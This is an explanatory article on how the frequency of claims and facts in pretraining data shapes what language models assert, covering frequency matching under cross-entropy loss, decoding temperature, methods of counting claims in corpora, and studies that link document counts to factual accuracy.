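# How the frequency of a claim in pretraining data predicts what language models assert

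## Claims, training text and how a model comes to assert something

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, that is full of claims about the world. Some claims appear in millions of documents and others in only one, and many contradict each other. Claim frequency is the number of times a claim appears in the training text, in any wording, or the number of documents that contain it. Researchers study it because it might let them predict, from the training text alone, what a model will state when asked.

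### What pretraining rewards

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior*, a survey (Chang and Bergen, 2023), gives the example of "preposterous", which may be split into three tokens. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes passages of the training text and assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. A procedure called gradient descent then changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token would get a slightly higher probability another time. The model has no copy of the text to consult afterwards, so whatever it retains of a claim is stored in its parameters.

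Gradient descent lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the loss if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong.

Suppose that writers answer some question with A in 70% of the documents that take it up and with B in the other 30%, and that the wording before the answer is the same each time. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss at that point is

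L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split in the documents. In natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 if the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If it gives the majority answer 0.99, the loss rises to 1.39, because three documents in ten continue with a token to which the model gave a probability of only 0.01.

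The same holds for any number of answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the standard proof. The loss in a given context equals a constant plus the divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026), a theoretical study of recommender systems, derives the version for a finite body of data, where the optimum for a context is the histogram of what followed it. Frequency matching means that a model gives each competing answer a probability equal to its share of the training text.

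Nothing in the formula measures whether an answer is true. Even if B is the true answer, a model that gave B a probability of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.95, and gradient descent would push it back towards A. Krestnikov (2026) writes in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that "models compress text, not reality". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood but would fail completely at the pretraining task.

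Truth can still indirectly affect what a model learns. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a toy case in which each text gives either the true answer or a random one. A model that can tell the two kinds of text apart reaches a lower loss than one that cannot, because the answer in a truthful text is certain. Training therefore puts some pressure on the model to represent truthfulness. But the gain comes entirely from predicting the text better, and a model would gain in the same way from recognizing a conspiracy theorist's blog and continuing it accordingly.

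### From probabilities to an answer

To turn the model's probabilities into text, the software that runs the model picks a token, appends it and repeats. The rule for picking is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature falls towards 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

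At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the example's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. The model then produces A about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58).

| Decoding method | Output is A | Output is B |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

A claim that has a clear but contested majority in the training text can thus appear in nearly all of a model's outputs, with no change in what the model has learned. Someone who saw only greedy outputs could not tell whether 51%, 70% or all of the writers made the claim.

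This arithmetic assumes that a single token determines the answer. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with the less likely token have 40% of the probability. Their share falls to 31% at a temperature of 0.5, but squaring and rescaling the probabilities of complete answers lowers it to 21%. Differences in wording can even make greedy decoding output the minority claim. Suppose that 70% of writers answer A, opening with three different words in equal measure, and 30% answer B, all opening with the same word. Each of A's openings then gets about 23% and B's gets 30%, so greedy decoding outputs B.

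*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated when all the wordings of an answer are added up. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all models fresh from pretraining were well calibrated when they answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. Where their confidence was 70%, they were right about 70% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining should remove errors in confidence that are easy to correct. If a model were 70% confident on questions where it was right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the loss. The result supports frequency matching only indirectly, because the study compared confidence with correct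 answers to trivia and mathematics questions and did not count documents in the training data.

### Assertions and beliefs

An assertion is whatever the model states when someone asks. A belief is an assertion that stays stable across wordings and tasks. A model that samples from the 70/30 split at a temperature of 1 will assert A in some conversations and B in others, so in this sense it has no belief about the matter. Greedy decoding would give A every time for the same prompt, but that stability comes from the decoding method, and rephrasing the question might make B more probable. To show a belief, a researcher has to ask the question in several ways and also set tasks whose results depend on the claim. Few studies do both, so most findings about claim frequency concern assertions rather than beliefs.

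The studies mostly use closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters, so that the answer doesn't reflect a page it has just retrieved. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked such questions about facts that had changed over time or that Wikipedia editors had disputed, and compared them with settled facts. They expected conflicting training documents to leave several competing answers in the model's probabilities. In three models of about seven billion parameters, they found more internal conflict over the changing and disputed facts.

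### Three questions in one

The statement that frequency predicts what models assert combines three questions, and answering one may not help answer the others.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) tested whether the frequency of a true fact in training text predicts whether a model knows it. They trained eight small models, of 172 to 432 million parameters, on English Wikipedia, then gave them multiple-choice questions about facts matched to sentences in that text. The models chose the right answer 26% to 33% of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, and 79% to 89% of the time for more frequent facts. A model may never learn a fact that has too few mentions, even if no popular claim competes with it.

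When several claims compete, both the number of documents making each claim and their relative proportions help predict which one a model asserts. A seven-to-three split has the same theoretical optimum in ten documents as in ten million, but a real model might learn the split almost exactly from ten million documents and retain nothing from ten.

Measuring a model cannot show whether a frequent claim is true, because that depends on the people who wrote the training text. If most of them are right, a model that follows the majority will seem well informed. If a misconception is popular, the same behaviour produces what researchers call an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely under the training text because people often write it. Frequency would then be a very good predictor of what the model asserts but a very poor guide to whether it is true.

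### Zipf's law and the long tail

Whether a model learns rare facts matters because nearly all facts are rare. This pattern resembles one that linguists first found in words, which is named after George Kingsley Zipf, the linguist who popularised it. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit the observation to Estoup. When the words of a text are ranked from most to least common, the word at rank r occurs about C/r^α times, where C is a constant and α is usually close to 1. The second word is then about half as common as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as common. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the text and "of" a little over 3.5%.

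Names follow much the same pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of countries in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish their data. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, a ratio of about 65 to 1, even though Luxembourg is not an obscure subject. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), facts in web text follow a roughly similar curve. The long tail is the large number of facts that each appear only a few times in the training text.

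If a million facts followed Zipf's law exactly with α = 1, and the most frequent appeared a million times, the top thousand would account for about 52% of all mentions. The rarest 900,000 would appear fewer than ten times each and together account for 16%. Real counts are similarly lopsided. *LMEnt* (2025) groups the entities in Wikipedia by how many links point to them, and its middle and tail groups together hold 99.7% of all entities.

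### Frequency matching as a baseline

Pretraining produces a base model, which developers put through post-training before release. They train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Unlike the pretraining loss, these rewards can depend on whether an answer is right. Kalai and colleagues credit post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training also makes a model's probabilities match the proportions of claims in its training text less closely, since GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found many post-trained models overconfident.

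Even for base models, frequency matching describes the point of lowest loss, which real training doesn't reach. It is useful as a baseline because it turns a count of documents into a specific number, 0.7 in the example, that researchers can compare a model against. Krestnikov uses it this way in experiments on contradictory text.

Departures are likely partly because models generalise. The 70/30 example assumed that the same wording came before the answer each time, but in natural text almost no context longer than a few words ever repeats, so the model has no set of answer frequencies to copy. It has to pool similar contexts, which may have little to do with the claim. Chan and colleagues asked models which of two countries is larger. France has 211.5 million mentions in their corpus and Brazil 67.3 million, though Brazil covers about fifteen times the area. Early in training, models tended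 to choose the more frequent name, regardless of size. This can happen even if no one has written that France is larger than Brazil. Choosing the more frequent name is a fair rule of thumb, because larger countries do tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). When the researchers trained small models on text with roughly equal mentions of each country, the early preference became much weaker, which is good evidence that the uneven counts had caused it. Later in training, models with enough relevant examples came to favour the correct answer, but they still did better when the correct country was also the more frequent one.

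Limited capacity is another reason. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, analysed how hard it is for a network to store a distribution over k equally likely continuations. In their simplified model, the number of contexts that a network of a given size can store is proportional to 1/k, so a question with two equally common answers takes up about as much capacity as two questions with one answer each. For uneven splits, they replace k with the exponential of the entropy. This gives 1.84 for the 70/30 question, so a contested claim of that kind takes nearly twice as much capacity to store as a settled one.

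A small model trained on artificial text with known probabilities was less accurate when the true distribution was more evenly spread, even among contexts that appeared equally often. The model erred by giving some probability to words that never followed those contexts in the training text. A comparison of two OLMo-2 models on natural text showed the same pattern less clearly, using the larger model's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones. These errors spread a model's probabilities more evenly than the text does, while a low temperature concentrates its output on the most likely words. The two effects can offset each other, so a model's answers can come close to the proportions in the documents even when its probabilities do not.

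## How researchers count a claim in training data

To compare a model's answers with the proportions in its training text, researchers need to know how many documents make each claim. Writers word the same claim in too many ways to search for it directly, so researchers count something easier to find, such as names or exact phrases. The errors in the count depend on what they choose.

### Documents that name both the subject and the answer

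Researchers usually estimate a claim's frequency by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, a number called the relevant document count. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) computed it for five large text corpora in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, whether or not they say he was born there.

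The researchers began with entity linking, in which a program finds names in a text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as one person. Linking all 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.

Kandpal and colleagues then ran the same program on the questions and accepted answers in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions. When a question had several accepted answers, they used the entity that appeared most often among them. If the question named several entities, they chose the one that shared the most documents with the answer. The relevant document count is the number of documents that appear on both entities' lists. They dropped any question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant a linking error.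 The method therefore can't show how models handle facts missing from their training text.

A document can mention two names without stating the fact that connects them. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that had been counted as relevant. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the other 40% contained nothing useful.

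The share of counted documents that state the fact probably varies between questions. Paris and France, for example, appear together in many documents that have nothing to do with which city is the capital. If the share were a third for every question, all the counts would be about three times too high, but the order of the facts would not change. Such an error would matter little, because researchers usually compare facts whose counts differ by factors of ten or more. The check also covered only documents that the program had found, so it can't show how many the program missed.

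Counting only the subject or only the answer is simpler, and a model's accuracy also rises with either count. But neither count correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Single-name counts seem to predict accuracy elsewhere only because a common name also tends to appear with the other name in more documents.

### Exact wording

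Researchers can also count a particular string of words. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a tool that does this in under 20 milliseconds on average, even in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "an" are next to each other, in second and third place, so the tool only has to find the first and last of them to get a count of two. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding either end takes about 40 comparisons in 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues indexed four corpora with five trillion tokens in total. Users can also combine strings, for example to find documents that contain both a name and a date.

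A search for an exact string counts every match but misses the same claim in other wording, and a long string misses most variants. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of academic papers together with the first author's name. For 134 papers with more than 4,096 citations each, they found an average of 1.88 matches per paper in RedPajama, an open corpus of web text and other sources. A single paper supplied 225 of the roughly 250 matches. Such widely cited papers almost certainly appear more often than this. Zhong and colleagues warn that small differences in capitalisation and punctuation greatly affect these counts.

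Short strings, by contrast, produce counts that are too high. When the same researchers searched Google for a paper called "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, they got 49.3 million results, although the paper has no citations.

Searching for every known name of an entity catches more of the variants. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) did this for Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus, using the alternative names in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their compressed index took 20 minutes to look up 100 entities, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. But a string search counts every "Buffalo" the same way, whether it means the city, the animal or the football team.

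### Mentions during training

*LMEnt* deals with ambiguous names by annotating a smaller corpus, English Wikipedia, much more carefully. An article about a player for the Buffalo Bills may call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". To catch all of these, the researchers combined the links Wikipedia's editors added, an entity linker, and a coreference resolution program, which works out what a phrase like "the team" refers to.

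The researchers then retrieved passages for 1,000 entities and had another language model judge whether each passage really mentioned the right one. At least 97% did, however many passages they retrieved. When they instead ran a string search for the entity's main name, the share fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. It fell to 27% with a string search that ignored capitals and included alternative names, which added more noise than useful matches. A manual check of 112 annotated mentions found three errors, one of which linked a Bangladeshi political slogan, "March Ahead", to a 1929 musical.

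*LMEnt* also records the training step at which a model processed each passage, and it includes thousands of copies of its models saved during training. Researchers can therefore count how often a pair of names had appeared in a model's training data by a given point, instead of using the total for the whole corpus.

The drawback is that annotation takes a lot of computing time. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens, about 0.09% of what OLMo-2's developers used, and annotating it took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At the same rate, a corpus a thousand times larger would take more than 13 years on that hardware.

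Counting plain names scales better. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, searched about two trillion tokens of Dolma for some 10,000 names in about a day, using 900 processors. They counted two names as co-occurring only if both appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. Developers often split long documents into several sequences, so whole-document counts include pairs that the model never processed together. The sequence counts were still roughly 94% of the document counts.

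### Proxies for closed models

The developers of most widely used models don't publish their training data, so researchers have to use a proxy for how often a claim appears in it. A common proxy is how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets. But page views measure how often people read about a subject rather than how often they write about it, and they give the same number for every fact about that subject. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, *LMEnt* found that accuracy tracked the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer more closely than it tracked page views. This was also true for three models whose training data went beyond Wikipedia.

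Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly publications, as a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32 works, to climate change, with about 1.2 million. In their main analysis of 16 models, model size explained 42.1% of the variation in the quality of the references, and the topic counts explained another 17.8%.

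The topic counts are clearly informative, but what they measure is less clear. A field with a million papers has more papers to remember, but each paper may not be mentioned much more often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count mixes the number of facts with how often each fact is repeated. They also had no access to the models' training data, so they couldn't check how well the proxy matched it.

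Zhong and colleagues tried to check their proxy, the number of citations a paper has. The average number of matches in two open corpora generally rose with citations, as did the average number of Google results after they removed the most extreme fifth of papers in each group. This supports citations as a guide to groups of papers, but less so to individual papers, because the researchers considered both corpus matches and Google results too unreliable to use on their own.

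Some researchers have identified rare entities by how seldom they appear in Wikidata, but this is a poor proxy for how seldom they appear in training data. When He and colleagues compared Wikidata counts with counts in the pretraining corpus Dolma, on logarithmic scales, the correlation was only 0.29.

### Why one corpus can stand in for another

Counts from another corpus are a better-supported proxy. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in each of their five corpora, then compared the counts using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two corpora put the questions in the same order.

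| | Wikipedia | OpenWebText | C4 | Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (English part) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pile | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | |
| C4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | | |
| OpenWebText | 0.91 | | | |

The Pile mixes 22 sources, C4 is a filtered crawl of the web, and OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to. A fact that is common in one of these corpora is still usually common in the others, probably because all three are large samples of much the same body of writing, in which the same subjects recur. Counts are higher in a larger corpus, but the order of facts by count changes little. The Pile is about 21 times as large as OpenWebText, and the correlation between their counts is still 0.96.

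When different developers train models on English web text, the same facts will therefore tend to be common in each model's training data and the same facts rare, which is one reason to expect the models to share errors. This similarity also lets researchers use an open corpus to study a closed model. Kandpal et al. estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText. He et al. applied their Dolma counts to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training data is undisclosed. OLMo-2 models had been more likely to accept that a famous person has an obscure sibling than that the obscure person has the famous one. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 showed the same asymmetry for siblings and spouses, but not consistently for places that border each other.

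The correlations are weaker evidence about the rarest facts, because TriviaQA's questions are mostly about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also used the same linking program on every corpus, so any name it consistently misread would make the corpora look more alike. Most importantly for contested claims, the correlations compare different questions, not competing answers to the same question. The most discussed questions could be largely the same in two corpora even if 70% of the writers answer A in one and 45% in the other.

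### Estimating counts from the model

It is also possible to work backwards from a model to its training data. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it turns a vector, or list of numbers, that represents Miles Davis into another that produces "trumpet". The full calculation is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula approximates it for nearly every subject:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector, o is the output vector, and the matrix W and the vector b stay the same for the whole relation. Merullo and colleagues fitted the formula on eight examples per relation, then tested whether they could use it to edit the subject's vector so that the model gave a different answer of their choice. Success on this test correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training data.

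They then trained a statistical model to predict counts from how well the formula worked, the language model's accuracy, and the probability it assigned to the right answer. For relations not used in training, about 70% of the estimates of how often an answer appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count. The method also transferred from OLMo to GPT-J, which was trained on different data, and 65% of the estimates there were that close. Always guessing the average count was that close 31% of the time.

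The method was less useful for estimating how often a subject and answer appear together, which is the count closest to claim frequency. In GPT-J, 76% of these estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 57% for guessing the average. In the reverse test, on OLMo, however, the figures were 68% and 67%. Individual estimates can also be far off. For "Princess Diana", the true count was 27,094, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry.

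### From documents to exposures

Even a perfect count of documents may not match what a model saw. If a thousand websites copy the same press release, it counts as a thousand documents in raw web text, but a model whose developers removed duplicates may have seen it only once. Developers also filter web text heavily, and they often repeat sources they consider good and use only part of the others. The number of times a model meets a claim in pretraining is therefore a weighted sum over the sources:

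exposures = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

where n is the number of documents in a source that make the claim and w is the average number of times training uses a document from that source. Suppose that 100 web pages make claim A and 40 encyclopedia articles make claim B. If the developers use half of the web pages once and every encyclopedia article three times, the model meets A 50 times and B 120 times. A plain count would name the wrong claim as the more frequent one. Researchers can correct for this only if the developers publish the weights as well as the text.

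### Mentions and endorsements

A document can also mention a claim without asserting it. Suppose many people believe that Ilse Varga, an invented composer, was born in Vienna, when she was actually born in Trieste. The documents about her might divide as follows.

| What the document does | Names Varga and Vienna | Names Varga and Trieste |
|---|---|---|
| States that she was born in Vienna | 350 | 0 |
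| Corrects the mistake and gives Trieste | 150 | 150 |
| Reports the belief without taking sides | 100 | 0 |
| States only that she was born in Trieste | 0 | 200 |
| Names her and the city for another reason | 400 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Of the relevant documents, 1,000 mention Vienna and 400 mention Trieste, but 350 endorse each city. Frequency matching predicts that the model will give Vienna a probability of 0.71 if the researcher counts mentions and 0.5 if the researcher counts endorsements. Each new article that corrects Vienna to Trieste adds one to both mention counts, although it endorses only Trieste.

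Endorsements aren't necessarily the better predictor, because a model may learn the link between Varga and Vienna even from documents that deny it. Experiments with text labelled as false test this directly. To compare the two predictors in real data, researchers have to classify documents by whether they endorse the claim. A random sample would be enough. If 35% of 300 sampled documents endorse the claim, the margin of error is about five percentage points. A language model could classify the documents, much as one judged the passages for *LMEnt*.

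Many misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, are harder to count than this one because they involve no pair of names to search for. Ordinary facts, such as Dante's birth in Florence, are easier to count because few writers deny them.

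## How accuracy rises with the number of times a fact appears

For ordinary facts such as Dante's birthplace, a model is more likely to answer correctly if more pretraining documents mention both the subject and the answer. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Kandpal and colleagues measured this in 2022, on models that are now old. Researchers have since found the same relationship in newer models and in other languages, though frequency predicts average accuracy across many questions much better than it predicts whether a model will answer a single question correctly.

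### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal and colleagues tested the multilingual BLOOM models, which have 560 million to 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 20 billion. Each prompt contained four example questions with their answers, followed by a question from TriviaQA. The models answered by greedy decoding, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They then grouped the questions by the number of relevant documents, with each group spanning a tenfold range.

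The largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when the pretraining data contained about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained about 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, the first ten points take about 90 extra documents and the last ten take about 9,000, so each added document helps less. Accuracy on Natural Questions was lower but rose in a similar way.

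At ten points of accuracy per tenfold increase in documents about a fact, developers would gain little by collecting more web text. Different web corpora contain much the same facts in much the same proportions, so a corpus five times as large would have about five times as many documents for each fact, which would add about seven points. Kandpal and colleagues also expected only small gains from larger datasets.

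Larger models learned more from the same documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Questions about obscure facts might be harder for reasons unrelated to training data, such as complicated wording. To check, Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on Natural Questions, where five annotators had answered each question with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The researchers scored one annotator's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare entities tend to be simpler, and that the Wikipedia articles about them are shorter and easier to search.

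The annotators were reading, though, while the models were answering from memory. People who had to answer from memory would probably also do worse on obscure facts. A fairer test gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer. Their accuracy then fell as the document count rose, much as people's did. The models could therefore understand the rare questions and find the answers in a text, but they lacked the facts needed to answer from memory.

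### Retraining without the documents

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest.

Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

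The second model had less text, so it also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed. This doesn't separate the effect of removing documents from the effect of shorter training, which could lower accuracy on those questions too. A better control would be a third model trained on C4 with a random 30% of documents removed. Still, the overall drop was slight and the drop on frequent facts was large, so shorter training probably explains only a small part of the drop on frequent facts.

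The experiment can't show which part of a document matters. Many documents counted as relevant to a fact don't state it, and deleting a whole document also removes everything else in it about the subject. The drop in accuracy could therefore come partly from losing sentences that don't state the fact.

### Averages and individual facts

Kandpal and colleagues averaged over hundreds of questions at a time. Predicting whether a model knows one particular fact is much harder.

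In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tried to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. They sampled facts of 16 types from Wikidata to write 14,000 questions, called PopQA, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 in the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

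Some of the models' correct answers on PopQA were guesses. Models often named the right country for a person or place, even an obscure one, probably because names give clues. When a question had few possible answers, they often gave the most common one, such as red when asked for a colour. A model can therefore answer some questions correctly without having learned the facts, which makes accuracy rise less steeply with frequency.

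In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model trained mostly on English, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. Because they had access to the training data, they could count the documents that contained the names of both the fact's subject and its object as written in that language. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was already 0.95 after 125 billion tokens of training, and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved afterwards.

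The correlation of 0.93 is based on the share of facts recalled at each level of frequency, so it doesn't show how well frequency predicts individual answers. To test that, the researchers chose the count in each language that best separated the facts OLMo got right from those it got wrong, and predicted a correct answer for every fact above it. The table compares this rule with one that ignores frequency and always predicts the more common outcome in that language. The table excludes facts whose names are spelled the same in another of the languages.

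| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Threshold rule is right | Ignoring frequency is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 5 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| French | 19 | 62.4% | 60.4% |
| Russian | 201 | 70.2% | 69.0% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The rule adds almost nothing in English or Arabic. In English, nearly all the facts are common and OLMo knows most of them, so frequency does little to separate the facts it knows from those it doesn't. In Arabic, nearly all the counts are low, but OLMo answered 210 questions correctly, 209 of them about facts below the threshold.

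Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMo had learned most of these facts from English text, because its internal representations of the questions were closer to those of the English versions than was the case for equally rare facts it got wrong. If so, a useful count has to include documents in every language. But transfer from English may not explain all of the surprising answers, since many were about continents and religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right.

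### Learning and forgetting during training

A total count also doesn't show when a fact appeared in training. *LMEnt* tested its one-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps and counted the passages in each interval that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. It recorded a fact as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right over the interval, and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

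The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, and learned 8% of the facts with ten or fewer. One reason may be that it had learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget. The test also records any change in the model's answer, so a fact whose answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives could count as learned at one checkpoint and forgotten at the next.

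The model learned the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) was at its lowest. OLMo's performance in English levelled off early, but most of the English facts in that study were common, whereas PopQA consists mainly of rare ones, which a model may take longer to learn.

The wording of the passages may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 shared passages, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that gave both names, instead of a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". The difference was smaller for less frequent facts and absent for the rarest. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that one fact can be easier to learn than another with the same count.

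### A formula for size and frequency

Larger models and more documents both raise accuracy, so researchers want to know how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. In their study of scholarly references, Smith and colleagues fitted a formula that includes both model size and the number of documents. They checked all 8,913 references their 38 models produced.

An automated service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues. It gave each reference a score, which rose with matching details and fell with contradictory ones. The researchers multiplied this by a second score for relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers in 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference contained at least one error. One of the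 researchers co-founded the service, so the others carried out this check.

The formula is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is almost flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, where quality is 0.5.

Smith and colleagues offer superposition as an explanation for this shape. A network has to store more facts than it has separate directions for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. In their account, more mentions strengthen a fact's signal, more parameters reduce the interference, and the model recalls the fact if the signal is strong enough relative to the interference. The logarithm of the signal-to-interference ratio is a sum of one term for frequency and one for model size. They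 say their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

The formula was fitted to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, from four families and with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The fit gave α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19, and explained 60% of the variation in quality (R² = 0.60) across 384 combinations of model and topic. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between families. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with the same number of parameters, had 0.05.

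Within single model families, R² was between 0.74 and 0.94. These fits of quality against model size are much weaker evidence than such high values would usually be, because each fit uses only three to six models, and a line through three points will almost always fit well.

Suppose that one topic has a tenth as many scholarly works as another. Then log₁₀ S is lower by 1, and the sum inside σ is lower by β, or 0.46. To make up for this, α log₁₀ P has to rise by the same amount:

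1.48 × log₁₀(P₂/P₁) = 0.46

P₂/P₁ = 10^(0.46/1.48) ≈ 2.05

A model therefore has to be about twice as large to do equally well on a topic that is ten times rarer. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.35 from a model with 70 billion parameters. For a topic with 1,000 works, the same model's predicted quality falls to 0.25, and a model would need about 143 billion parameters to reach 0.35. Moving both coefficients by one standard error in opposite directions changes the size ratio to about 1.9 or 2.3. The researchers also ran a simpler test that checked only whether the title belonged to a real paper, and the coefficients fitted to those results give a ratio of 1.8.

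The ratio of 2.05 probably understates how much larger a model must be to recall a particular fact that is ten times rarer, because S counts works on a topic rather than mentions of a fact. A topic with a tenth as many papers may still have one or two famous ones that writers cite just as often, and the models were free to choose which papers to list.

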